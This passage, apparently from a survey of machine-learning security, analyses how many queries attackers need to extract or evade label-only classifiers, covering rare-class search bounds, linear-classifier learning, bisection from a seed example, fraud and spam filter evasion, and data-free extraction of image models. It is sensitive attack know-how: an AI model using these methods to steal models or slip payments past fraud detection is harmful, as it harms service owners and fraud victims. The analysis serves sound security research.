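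Doctors use the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to readers of reports in which none of more than 30 patients had suffered a given complication. A surgeon who has performed 50 operations without a complication can't exclude a complication rate of nearly 6%. *Missing data as data* adds that a zero count is stronger evidence of absence when the sample covers nearly the whole population, as when 99% of a city's residents report no burglary. Attackers can seldom cover that much of the input space, since even a billion queries cover less than a thousandth of the 40-bit strings.

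The constant surrogate's fidelity on the query distribution is 1 − p, so the rule gives a lower bound on it. After 10,000 misses, the attacker can claim with 95% confidence that fidelity on further inputs from this distribution is above 99.97%. If the evaluator draws test inputs from the same distribution, the attack succeeds by this measure even if the attacker never finds the class.

In Angluin's single-string class, identifying the string with certainty takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 queries. If the learner instead receives labelled strings at random and is tested on strings from the same source, the number it needs grows only in proportion to n, for a fixed tolerance and confidence. The learner outputs the secret string if it appears in the sample, and otherwise any string that hasn't appeared. This works because a string that turns up often will probably be in the sample, and missing one that rarely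 turns up adds little error. If the learner may also output the constant surrogate, 300 random strings are enough for an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, however long the strings are.

The guarantee holds only if the queries are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An attacker who sends 10,000 small variations of one allowed payment and always gets "allow" has learned only about payments close to that one.

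The limit is also weaker for distributions other than the one the queries were drawn from. If the natural distribution makes some sets of inputs up to c times as likely as the query distribution does, the limit on the class's natural share rises from 3/q to 3c/q. For the four-field transaction model, c is at least 100, because the flagged class makes up 0.01% of uniform queries and 1% of real payments. Ten thousand uniform misses therefore can't exclude a natural share of 3%. If natural inputs are spread evenly over a box with sides of 0.9 in 1,000 dimensions, c is about 10⁴⁶, and the attacker can't learn anything about them from any feasible number of uniform misses.

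A small error rate can be expensive even when it is measured on the right distribution. Suppose a missed flag costs the thief 500 euros and a wrong flag costs 5 euros. In the earlier comparison on 10,000 natural transactions, the constant surrogate then costs 50,000 euros. The second surrogate, with 20 missed flags and 120 wrong ones, costs 10,600 euros.

### Real classes do not lie at random

The weak point of the qp bound is its assumption that no input has more than probability p of belonging to the rare class. Developers train classifiers on structured data, and an attacker can often guess some of that structure. The bound still holds if we replace p with the highest probability that the attacker can reasonably assign to any single input, but that probability may be much larger than the class's share of the space.

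The 40-bit combination is much easier to find if it is even slightly predictable. Suppose people choose it themselves, and 1% of them pick one of a thousand popular strings, such as all zeros. Querying those thousand strings then succeeds with probability 1%, which is 11 million times the probability for a random string.

Other regularities concern the shape of the class. A model with on/off features is monotone if switching a feature on can never change the answer from "flag" to "allow". If such a model flags anything, it flags the input with every feature on, so one query finds the class. Abasi and colleagues then give an efficient way to find the features that matter. Suppose the model flags an input whenever five particular features out of 1,000 are on. The attacker divides the features into ten groups and switches the groups off in turn. If the answer remains "flag", the group stays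 off. Otherwise, the attacker switches it back on. At most five groups can contain a feature that matters, so ten queries eliminate at least half of the features. Repeating this reduces the thousand features to five in about 80 queries. Linear classifiers have an even stronger regularity that the attacker can exploit.

Even an attacker who has found part of the class may need many queries to find the rest. Abasi and colleagues also construct monotone models with a hidden part. For example, a model with 60 features in six blocks of ten might flag every input in which at least one block is completely on. It may also flag one other input, in which exactly one feature is off in each block. There are 10⁶ such inputs, and a query can test only one of them. Knowing everything about the ordinary part of the class, and having any number of seed examples from it, doesn't help the attacker find the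 extra input. Angluin's argument also covers this case. If N possible classes share a common part and don't otherwise overlap, a learner needs N − 1 queries in the worst case to tell them apart.

In their experiment with copies of a clothing classifier, Jagielski and colleagues also ranked the test images by how typical they were. Under the most informative rankings, nearly all of the 90 copies agreed with the original on roughly the most typical half of the images. An attacker with an ordinary picture of a shirt can therefore be fairly confident of hitting the class "shirt", and the random-placement assumption is badly wrong for such inputs. The result probably overstates what an outsider could predict, because the copies shared the original's training images. Agreement was much lower on uniform inputs, which suggests that trained networks are most predictable near natural data, the region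 an attacker without data has the most trouble reaching.

Some regions, however, are close to random. For example, someone who plants a backdoor can choose its trigger at random so that nobody can guess it. The bound then applies in full, no matter how the attacker chooses queries.

For ordinary models, the bound is more useful for inferring what a successful attack relies on. Suppose a label-only attack finds the rare class within 1,000 queries for 90% of the models in some family. By the same sum of probabilities, some input must belong to the rare class in at least 0.09% of those models. If a uniform random query has a hit rate of 10⁻¹², that input is about 900 million times as likely to hit, and the attacker must have had some reason to try it. Jagielski and colleagues similarly conclude that any attack claimed to achieve functional equivalence efficiently must make assumptions that exclude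 networks like the fifteen-unit one.

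## Linear classifiers: the cost of the first example and of the rest

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Logistic regression, a common choice for scoring credit and fraud, works this way when it returns only a class. For these models, theorists have proved nearly matching upper and lower limits on the number of queries needed for extraction. The limits separate the queries used to find the first rare example from those used afterward.

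Write the target model as

f(x) = sign(w·x + t),

where x is a list of d features, w is a list of d weights scaled to length 1, and t is zero or more. The model flags an input when w·x is below −t and allows it otherwise. Each class is a halfspace, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the boundary lies t units from the origin.

Suppose the features of natural inputs follow independent standard normal distributions, and the attacker draws random queries from the same distribution. The total w·x then follows a standard normal distribution too, however many features there are. The flagged class has the same share of natural inputs and of random queries, which is

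p = Pr(w·x < −t) = Φ(−t),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This hit rate is 1/2 at t = 0, 0.0013 at t = 3, 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at t = 4 and one in a million at t = 4.75. Unlike the boxes and balls considered earlier, this class doesn't become rarer as the number of features grows.

The attacker wants a surrogate that disagrees with the target model on at most a fraction ε of natural inputs. If p is below ε, the constant surrogate is already good enough, so the flagged class matters only when ε is smaller than p.

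### A boundary through the centre

When t = 0, the two classes are equally common, so the attacker sees both within a few queries. The attacker then only has to find the direction of w. Two boundaries through the centre disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so an error of 1% requires finding the direction to within 1.8 degrees.

The number of directions that differ from each other by at least a given error ε grows roughly like (1/ε)^d. By the counting limit on yes-or-no answers, telling them apart takes about d log(1/ε) queries. Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf (2026), in *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions*, list a matching upper bound for noise-free queries, so this is the right order of magnitude. (Their own quantum learner needs only about log(d/ε) queries, but it has to submit many inputs in superposition, which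 ordinary prediction services don't accept.)

*Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020) gives a simple method that comes close to the limit. It first submits d inputs, each with one feature set to 1 and the rest to 0, and each answer gives the sign of one weight. The weights that fit these signs form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. The method then finds the longest edge of the simplex and constructs an input whose answer shows which side of that edge's midpoint the true weights are on. It discards the other half of the simplex and repeats.

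For a model with 100 features, Kelner's bound is about 4,900 queries for an error of 1% and 8,100 for an error of 0.01%. An attacker who queries random inputs needs on the order of d/ε queries, where d is the number of features and ε is the error. That is 10,000 queries for an error of 1% and a million for an error of 0.01%.

The attacker can get this saving without constructing inputs. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) describe learners that receive a stream of random inputs and decide, as each one arrives, whether to have it labelled. When the boundary passes through the centre, they too need only about d log(1/ε) labels.

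### Moving the boundary off centre

The saving can disappear when the boundary moves away from the centre, even in two dimensions. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), Dasgupta places all the inputs on a circle. One possible target model allows every input. Each of the others uses a straight line to cut off and flag one short arc, which contains a share ε of the inputs, and the arcs don't overlap. Each query tests at most one arc, so the learner needs about 1/ε queries to identify the target model.

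The only difficult part is finding the first example of the smaller class. If that class has share p, Dasgupta's learner needs about 1/p random queries to see both labels. It then finds the two ends of the arc by binary search, which takes about log(1/ε) more. Within one family of models, the total ranges from about log(1/ε) queries when the circle is evenly split to about 1/ε when p is close to ε.

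Constructed queries help less than one might expect. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, let the learner query any point of a ball in d dimensions and still prove a lower bound of order

(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)),

with an unspecified factor that depends on d. The exponent is 1/3 in two dimensions, 0.82 in ten and 0.98 in a hundred.

The exponent is small in two dimensions because the queries are on the rim of the disc. A line that cuts off a millionth of the disc's area also cuts off about 0.5% of its rim, so about 190 evenly spaced queries on the rim must hit the piece, while random queries inside the disc would take a million on average to hit it. In d dimensions, a cap of height h has a volume proportional to h^((d+1)/2), and about h^(−(d−1)/2) such caps fit side by side around the ball. Setting the cap's volume to ε gives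 the bound. When d is large, almost all the volume is already near the surface, so querying the surface gains little.

This is consistent with Wang and Dughmi, whose learner can locate a line in a square with about log(1/ε) constructed queries. A line that cuts a piece off a square always cuts off a corner, so the learner can find the piece by querying the four corners. This method can't be used in a ball, which has no corners, and is impractical in a 100-dimensional cube, which has about 10³⁰.

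Adding the two parts together, the cost of an off-centre boundary is at least of the order

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d log(1/ε).

The minimum appears because an attacker who has queried a few multiples of 1/ε random inputs, none of them flagged, can stop and submit the constant surrogate.

Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman warned in 2008 that such lower bounds need careful interpretation, because choosing queries does help in the limit, often exponentially. For a fixed target model, the 1/p queries for the first example are needed only once, and the logarithmic term eventually exceeds 1/p as ε shrinks. But with 100 features and p = 10⁻⁶, that happens only when ε falls below about 2^(−10,000), so the 1/p term dominates for any budget an attacker might really have.

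Hopkins and colleagues also show that the obstacle disappears if the learner can ask which of two inputs has the higher total w·x. About d log(1/ε) queries are then enough, up to smaller factors. The comparison is informative even when the model allows both inputs.

### Why a file of inputs keeps the price high

Suppose the attacker has a file of m unlabeled natural inputs and can query only those. Finding the first hit takes about 1/p queries. All flagged inputs lie on the same side of one flat boundary, so one might hope that the first hit leads quickly to the others.

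Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this hope fails in high dimensions. For any way of choosing queries from the file, some target model with minority share p requires on the order of

d/(p log m)

queries, up to further logarithmic factors. With fewer, the surrogate's error exceeds p/2 with probability at least 2/3. Labelling random inputs costs about d/ε, so an attacker who wants an error comparable to p gains almost nothing from choosing, unless the file contains exponentially many inputs.

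This happens because random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two inputs is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For independent normal inputs, it is typically about 1/√d. A flagged input with 10,000 features has a length of about 100, but its component towards the boundary is only about 4 when t = 4. The other components don't affect the model's answer. Another input from the file shares hardly any of that component towards the boundary, so knowing that the model flags the first input barely helps predict whether it flags the second.

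Averaging many flagged inputs preserves the 4 units towards the boundary that they have in common, while the irrelevant part shrinks by a factor of the square root of the number averaged. With 10,000 features, the two parts become equal after about 600 flagged inputs, and the average gives a good idea of where to look only from that point on.

The proof has to rule out cleverer uses of the answers, including those that exploit the many inputs the model allows. It starts by showing that a learned surrogate can be used to find hits. A surrogate with error at most p/2 must flag at least a fraction p/2 of the inputs, and the target model agrees with at least half of those flags. Querying flagged inputs would then produce d hits with only about 2d more queries. So if finding d hits takes many queries, learning the surrogate must too.

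It then extends the argument behind the qp bound from one hit to k hits. In an attack of r queries, the k hits can fall in at most (er/k)^k different patterns, where e is 2.718. Once the pattern is fixed, so are the k inputs in it, and a random boundary flags all k nearly perpendicular inputs with a probability of about p^k. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most about

(erp/k)^k,

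which is tiny unless r is at least of the order k/p.

How much the first hit helps in finding a second depends on the number of features, d. If t = 4, a random input has a 0.003% chance of being flagged. In a file of a billion inputs with 10,000 features each, the input closest in direction to the first hit has a cosine of about 0.06 with it, and its chance of being flagged is still only about 0.009%. With 100 features, the closest input has a cosine of about 0.55 and a chance of more than 1%, so the second hit takes far fewer queries than the first.

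The theorem's hidden factors allow for this. The proof can handle a number of hits k proportional to d/(t⁴ log m). At t = 4 and a billion inputs, that is roughly one hit for every 5,300 features, before an unspecified constant. The result therefore matters for models with very many independent features, but for a fraud model with 100 fields it adds no queries to those needed for the first hit.

### Constructed inputs pay for the search once

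An attacker who can construct inputs doesn't have to wait for the file to contain a neighbour of the first hit. Diakonikolas and colleagues give an algorithm for this case with a total cost of about

min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × polylog(1/ε),

where polylog stands for some fixed power of the logarithm. The algorithm tolerates a target model that isn't exactly linear. If the best linear classifier disagrees with the target model on a share opt of inputs, the surrogate's error is at most a constant times opt, plus ε.

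The algorithm first estimates p from random queries. It starts with a guess near 1/2 and lowers it by a fifth at a time until it fits the share of flags among the answers. If p is smaller than a constant multiple of ε, the algorithm returns the constant surrogate and stops. Otherwise, the estimate also gives a rough value for t, the distance to the boundary. For example, a hit rate between one and two in a million puts t between 4.61 and 4.75. The algorithm tries closely spaced values across this range, because the next steps need only a rough value of t.

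The next task is to find a rough direction for w. The algorithm draws random inputs until the model flags one, which again takes about 1/p queries. Call this input x₀. It then submits variations

√(1 − ρ²) x₀ + ρz, with ρ = 1/t,

where z is a fresh random input each time. Most flagged inputs lie only just beyond the boundary. At p = 10⁻⁶, about 65% of them are within 1/t, or 0.21 units, and the model then flags between 31% and 68% of the variations. The attacker has gone from one flag in a million queries to an almost even split.

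An even split makes the answers informative. The attacker counts "allow" as 1 and "flag" as −1, multiplies each z by its answer, and averages the results. Steps in the direction of w make "allow" more likely and steps in the opposite direction make "flag" more likely, so the average points along w. About d log(1/ε) variations give a usable estimate of this direction. Averaging ordinary random inputs in the same way would also work in principle, but nearly every answer would be the same, and the signal would be so weak that the attacker would need about d/p queries.

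The algorithm then refines the direction. A small error in w changes the answers only for inputs close to the boundary, so the algorithm draws new queries from a thin slab around its current estimate of the boundary. These queries vary as much as natural inputs in every direction along the boundary, but much less across it. A short binary search moves the slab until both answers are common. The algorithm then uses about d queries from the slab to find which way to tilt the estimate, and thins the slab by a constant factor. It needs about log(1/ε) rounds, and the final position of the slab gives t.

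Each starting guess for t produces one candidate surrogate. The algorithm compares the candidates on inputs where they disagree and keeps a good one. This takes few queries because there are few candidates.

Only estimating p and searching for flagged inputs take a number of queries that depends on 1/p. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an attacker can skip both steps with a source of random minority examples, which they suggest might be an existing dataset. The attacker then needs a small number of these examples, growing only as a power of log(1/ε), and about d × polylog(1/ε) queries.

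The examples must be random members of the class, since most of the queries used to find the rough direction are close to a single seed example. If somebody else picks the seed, the target model could behave oddly in just that neighbourhood. For a random seed, this is unlikely as long as opt is much smaller than p.

A seed therefore helps an attacker who can construct inputs much more than one who has only a file of inputs, because in 10,000 dimensions the file contains no useful neighbours of the seed, and the first attacker can make as many as needed.

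The theorem alone doesn't show that the search takes most of the queries when the target model is noisy and of practical size. With 100 features and ε = 10⁻⁷, d log₂³(1/ε) is 1.3 million, which is more than the million queries that the search takes at p = 10⁻⁶. For an exactly linear model, the count is d log₂(1/ε), or about 2,300.

### An exception for very long inputs

Against an exactly linear target model, the attacker can avoid the search with the earlier trick of querying far from the origin. Krivcenko and colleagues do this more systematically. A line through the origin crosses the boundary at exactly one point, unless the line is parallel to the boundary, and binary search can find that point.

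Suppose p = 10⁻⁶ and the attacker picks a random direction. Natural inputs have a length of about √d. The attacker submits inputs of one, two, four and eight times that length, in both the chosen direction and its opposite. The classifier flags at least one of these eight inputs for more than half of all directions, whatever the number of features.

The attacker doesn't always need absurdly large inputs. Suppose a service accepts values up to five standard deviations from the mean, and no single weight dominates. If the attacker sets each feature at random to one of its two limits, the standard deviation of w·x is about five times what it is for natural inputs. The model then flags about 17% of the queries, so the attacker needs about six queries on average to find the first positive example.

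The label noise that Diakonikolas and colleagues warn about can be very small. With 100 features, the probability that a natural input is longer than 20, twice the typical length, is less than 10⁻³⁵. A target model could return "allow" for every input longer than 20 and still agree with a linear classifier on all but 10⁻³⁵ of natural inputs. Distant queries would then find no examples of the rare class. The attacker would have to search among inputs of natural length, where finding the first example again takes nearly 1/p queries.

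Here, noise means any departure from a linear rule, rather than the label errors it usually means in learning theory, because a prediction service gives the same answer each time. The trick works on logistic regression, which follows its linear rule everywhere, but may fail on a neural network, which can be almost linear on natural inputs and behave differently far from them. The trick also fails if the service rejects unusual values or replaces them with the nearest normal value.

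The table compares the order of the cost in each case, without constants and smaller factors.

| What the attacker can query | Boundary through the centre | Minority class with share p |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | d/ε | d/ε |
| Inputs chosen from a file of m | d log(1/ε) | at least d/(p log m), for an error of p/2 |
| Constructed inputs, slightly noisy target model | d × polylog(1/ε) | min(1/p, 1/ε) + d × polylog(1/ε) |
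| The same, with random minority examples supplied | d × polylog(1/ε) | d × polylog(1/ε) |
| Constructed inputs of any length, exactly linear target model | d log(1/ε) | d log(1/ε) |

### What a seed example buys

The value of a seed is easiest to see with plain bisection, the repeated halving of a line between a flagged input and an allowed one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, give the number of steps as

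⌈log₂(G/η)⌉,

where G is the starting gap, η is the gap the attacker will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. For one part in a million of the line's length, this gives the 20 queries counted earlier.

The attacker can use one seed for many lines, because there are plenty of allowed inputs for the other end. Searching 100 lines takes about 2,000 queries and gives 100 boundary points. If the target model is exactly linear and has 100 features, 100 boundary points in general position determine the whole boundary, so the attacker gets a close copy of the model. Small errors in the points can add up when the attacker fits a boundary through them. Halving each line ten more times makes every point about a thousand times more precise and takes another 1,000 queries.

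At p = 10⁻⁶, finding the seed by random queries takes a million queries on average, and three million for a 95% chance of success. The average search takes about 500 times as many queries as locating the 100 boundary points. At Amazon's old price, the search would cost $100 on average and the boundary points 20 cents. An attacker limited only by the price per query could afford both. If the service allows only 10,000 queries, the attacker has a 1% chance of finding the seed, but an attacker who already had one could use those queries to locate 500 boundary points.

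If the boundary is curved, 100 points approximate it only roughly. Nelson and colleagues study classifiers in which one of the two classes is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the class. They cite a result that the number of queries needed to copy such a classifier can grow exponentially with the number of features, even though each boundary point still takes few queries to find.

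### A seed for every region

A linear classifier is also convenient because all the inputs it flags form one connected region, whereas a real class may consist of several. For example, a fraud model might flag one pattern of payments typical of stolen cards and a quite different one typical of hijacked accounts. Bisection between a stolen-card payment and an allowed payment finds a point on the boundary of the stolen-card region, but the model's answers don't indicate where the hijacked-account region is.

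The search cost then applies to each region separately. Suppose the flagged class has a hit rate of 0.0001 in total, divided equally among ten regions. The first hit takes 10,000 random queries on average. Each region has a hit rate of 0.00001, and seeing all ten takes

(10/0.0001) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10),

or about 293,000 queries. Finding 100 boundary points around each region would add only 20,000.

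The problem is worse when the regions differ in size. If the stolen-card region has a hit rate of 10⁻⁴ and the hijacked-account region 10⁻⁶, the attacker will typically find about a hundred examples of the first before finding one of the second. Suppose the hijacked-account region also accounts for 1% of the flagged payments that customers actually make. A surrogate that misses this region can still reach 99% recall on "flag", but a fraud ring relying on it would wrongly expect payments from hijacked accounts to go through.

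Dasgupta's analysis of intervals on a line shows the same split, in the simplest setting, between the labels needed to find the first example and those needed afterwards. The model flags every number between two unknown limits. If the interval has probability r, finding it takes about 1/r labels, and the learner can then locate both ends with few more. If there were two separate intervals, an example from one would not shorten the search for the other.

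An attacker with two flagged inputs can partly check whether they belong to the same convex region by querying points on the line between them. If the model allows any of those points, the inputs are not in the same convex region, and each needs its own set of bisections. If the model flags every point tested, the inputs may well belong together. Neither result shows whether there is a third region elsewhere.

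### Attackers who start with a seed

Work on evading classifiers usually gives the attacker a seed from the start. Nelson and colleagues study a problem that Lowd and Meek posed in 2005, in which a spammer has a message that the filter blocks and wants the smallest change that gets it through. Nelson and colleagues assume that the spammer knows one blocked message and one that the filter lets through. They report that Lowd and Meek's version required three starting inputs: the message the spammer wants to send and one example from each class.

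This assumption is reasonable for a spammer, because the blocked message is the one the spammer already wants to send and normal mail is easy to find. Starting from these examples, the spammer can search for a low-cost change without copying the whole filter. Suppose the spammer knows that the lowest possible cost lies between 1 and 1,000 and wants to get within 10% of it. If each query settled whether a given cost was high enough, a binary search would take seven steps. In practice, each step takes several queries because the spammer has to try changes in many directions. Nelson and colleagues prove that the total number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features when the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature and one of the filter's two classes is convex.

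A fraud ring that wants to know why its payments fail already has a flagged payment, and perhaps hundreds, so the query counts in the evasion literature include all the queries it needs. A rival company that wants to steal the model may have only ordinary customers' transactions, or no data at all. It must first find a seed, which takes about a million additional random queries at p = 10⁻⁶.

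## Experiments in which the attacker starts without data

Researchers have studied data-free model extraction, in which the attacker starts with no data, mainly on image classifiers. The attacker knows the input format, such as colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and usually the number of classes, but has no images of the kind the target model classifies.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten equally common classes, such as ships, cats and trucks. A surrogate that always predicts the same class scores 10% on it, compared with 99% on the card transactions, so a complete failure is easy to see.

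### Training a generator on disagreement

The standard design comes from *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020), which trains the surrogate alongside a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. Both networks start with random weights, so the first images are noise.

The attack then alternates between training the surrogate and training the generator. The generator produces a batch of 256 images, the target model returns class probabilities for them, and the attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights to bring its outputs closer to those probabilities. After five such batches, the generator produces another, and the attacker adjusts the generator's weights so that the surrogate and target model differ more on its images. The next images therefore tend to be ones on which the surrogate still differs from the target model.

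The disagreement on an image x is

L(x) = Σ |vₖ(x) − sₖ(x)|,

where the sum runs over the classes, and vₖ and sₖ are the raw numbers that the target model and the surrogate compute for class k before turning them into probabilities. The attacker sees only the target model's probabilities, but can recover the raw numbers closely by taking logarithms and subtracting their mean. This choice of measure matters. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common way to compare probabilities, the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.1% to 76.7%.

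Truong and colleagues show four images generated late in the attack. The images look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10, but the surrogate still classifies real photographs well, so queries don't need to look natural to be useful.

### Why estimated gradients multiply the queries

To train the generator, the attacker needs the gradient of L, meaning how L changes as each pixel value changes. The surrogate's contribution follows from its weights, but the attacker can't see the target model's weights. Truong and colleagues instead nudge the image slightly in a random direction, query it again and measure the change:

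gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σ d × [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)]/ε × uᵢ.

Here d is the number of values in the image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), the uᵢ are m random vectors of length 1, and the step ε is 0.001. Each image takes m + 1 queries. Nudging every value separately would give a much better estimate but take 3,073 queries.

With one direction, a full round takes 1,280 queries to train the surrogate and 512 to train the generator. With ten directions, the generator takes 2,816, and only 31% of the queries train the surrogate directly. The better gradients didn't make up for the extra queries, as Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction and 20 million with ten.

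One direction works even though, in 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. The estimate always points towards more disagreement, so small steps add up. When Truong and colleagues reversed the estimate at random half the time, accuracy never rose above 20%.

The surrogate trained by Truong and colleagues reached 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million, compared with 95.5% for the target model. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, compared with the target's 96.2%. At Amazon's old price, 20 million queries would cost $2,000. Truong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that these counts exclude any queries used to choose settings such as learning rates.

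This way of estimating gradients fails when the target model returns only labels, because a step of 0.001 almost never changes the predicted class.

### Copying from labels alone

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoid the problem by training the generator on the surrogate's gradients, which the attacker can compute exactly, so updating the generator takes no queries. They also replace the generator's reward for disagreement with one reward for resembling a reference collection of images and another for spreading its images over the classes.

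In the data-free version, the reference collection is 50,000 computer-drawn images of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses. The attacker trains a generator to imitate these images, has the target model label a first set of generated images, and trains a surrogate on the labels. The attacker then alternates between training the generator and training the surrogate until the query budget runs out.

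With 8 million queries, this surrogate reached 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.6% for the target model. An earlier label-only method used 4 billion queries and reached about 50% on a similar target. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred equally common classes, Sanyal and colleagues reached 43.6% with 10 million queries, against 78.5% for the target model.

The choice of drawings made a large difference. In one comparison, large shapes alone gave 80.3%, small shapes alone 56.3%, and a mixture 85.9%. So this attacker has a fair idea of what photographs look like, despite having none. It's hard to say what the equivalent of a drawn ellipse would be for card transactions.

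### How evenly the images cover the classes

Few papers report how many generated images fall into each class, but Sanyal and colleagues do so for an attack on a CIFAR-10 model. Before they added the reward for spreading images over the classes, the generator produced very few images in three of the ten classes, although all ten are equally common among the CIFAR-10 photographs. Grey drawings also spread more evenly over the classes than coloured ones.

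In *MAZE* (2020), a surrogate trained on pure noise did even worse, reaching only 0.11 times the target model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what a surrogate that always predicts the same class would score.

The reward for even coverage uses the surrogate's probabilities. For a batch of images, let αₖ be the average probability that the surrogate gives to class k. The generator's reward is the entropy

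−Σ αₖ ln αₖ,

which is highest when all the averages are equal. With ten classes the maximum is ln 10, or 2.30. If the batch covers only seven classes evenly, the reward is ln 7, or 1.95, and the generator can raise it by producing images that the surrogate assigns to the other three.

With this term, the histogram became nearly flat and accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points. The gain is modest because the skewed generator was already producing some images in all or nearly all classes. The term corrects a shortage of images in a class by using what the surrogate has learned from the few examples it has.

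### When the attacker doesn't know how many classes there are

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the number of classes. The attack trains two surrogates and rewards the generators for images on which the surrogates disagree. The reward also includes the same kind of entropy term. As in the method of Sanyal and colleagues, the generators learn without extra queries. The attack uses eight generators so that if one produces too many images of one class, the others can compensate.

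When the target model returns a new label, the attack adds an output for that label to both surrogates and creates a separate memory for its examples. The attack divides a fixed total capacity equally among the memories. Each surrogate trains on equal numbers of stored examples from every class found so far. When a memory is full, the attack tends to discard the examples that are easiest for the surrogates.

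The attack also selects its queries from 1,000 candidate images that the generators produce. The surrogates predict a class for each candidate, and the attack submits 250, taking equal numbers from each predicted class and preferring those on which the surrogates disagree most. With ten known classes, that is 25 images per class. If a class has too few candidates, the attack fills half of the gap with the images that cause the most disagreement and half at random.

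All of this needs at least two classes. If the target model has returned only one label, the surrogates give that class a probability of 1 for every image. By the published formulas, their training loss is then zero and the entropy term is constant. The surrogates also can't disagree with each other. The attack therefore has almost nothing to learn from until a second label appears.

Rosenthal and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time to an earlier method, DisGUIDE, which already rewards even coverage. One target model was a simple network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. DisGUIDE's surrogate had an accuracy of 11.35% in all nine runs. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so the surrogates almost certainly predicted "1" for every image. Adding the class-balanced memory raised the average accuracy to 48.6%, and the complete method reached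 54.9%.

The entropy term didn't prevent the collapse, probably because it depends on the surrogates' own predictions, which are a poor guide to the target model's classes when the surrogates are bad.

The class-balanced memory helped much less in other tests. It raised accuracy from 22.0% to 28.8% on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell from 38.9% to 27.1% on one network trained on a subset of ImageNet (a large photograph collection). Selecting the queries slightly lowered average accuracy on both CIFAR-10 networks. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that each component improves accuracy, but the evidence is better for the complete method, which did significantly better than the baseline in ten of the thirteen main tests and significantly worse in one.

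### What happens with fewer queries

CaBaGE reached 89.3% on CIFAR-10 with 8 million labels, but only 26% to 33% with 250,000, depending on the target network. With 250,000 labels, it still did better than the methods Rosenthal and colleagues compared it with.

They also found that the published code for IDEAL, a competing method, undercounted its queries. The code sent flipped or shifted copies of each image to the target model but counted them all as one query. By their calculation, the true number of queries was 2 times the reported number on most datasets and 162 times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

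*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five earlier data-free methods with 5,000 labels each. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, all five scored between 10.5% and 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The test is harsh, since the method of Sanyal and colleagues normally uses 50,000 queries to train its first surrogate, but it shows that these methods are far from working on a small budget.

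Other researchers have tried to use fewer queries by starting with a better generator. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists QUDA (Lin et al., 2023), a label-only method that combines a weak generative prior (a rough model of what images look like) with reinforcement learning. More recent attacks use image generators called diffusion models that someone else has already trained on a huge collection of pictures.

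Shi and colleagues prompt a diffusion model with the name of each class, as in "a photo of a church", and train the surrogate on the generated images. The surrogate reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 labels from the target model. It had already reached 80.6% without any queries, so nearly all of its accuracy came from the diffusion model and the class names. Such a surrogate may suit a thief, but it would be of little use to a fraud ring because so little of what it learned came from the target model's answers.

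Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, search the images that a diffusion model can produce for those on which the target model is least certain. They report 41.5% agreement with the target model on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 labels and 83.1% after 100,000. There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the target model's answer, which is zero for every image when the answer is only a label, so it cannot guide the search as described. They also credit the method of Truong and colleagues with 85.2% after 100,000 labels, but Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries that returned full probabilities to reach 85%.

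The table lists the main CIFAR-10 results for one common type of target network, ResNet-34.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | Answers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Random generator | Scores | 20 million | 88.1% accuracy |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Drawn shapes | Labels | 8 million | 84.5% accuracy |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Random generators | Labels | 8 million | 89.3% accuracy |
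| Rosenthal and colleagues | Random generators | Labels | 250,000 | 26.0% accuracy |
| Shi and colleagues | Diffusion model and class names | Labels | 5,000 | 81.5% accuracy |
| Thesia and Suthar | Diffusion model | Labels | 2,000 | 41.5% agreement |
| Thesia and Suthar | Diffusion model | Labels | 100,000 | 83.1% agreement |

### Ten large classes are not one tiny class

Finding the classes probably takes a small share of the queries in these experiments. If generated images were spread evenly across the classes, an attacker would need on average about 29 queries to see all the classes in a ten-class problem, and about 519 to see all hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Even a class that received 0.1% of the images would appear about 50 times in 50,000 queries. Most of the millions of queries go towards learning complicated boundaries between classes the attacker has already seen.

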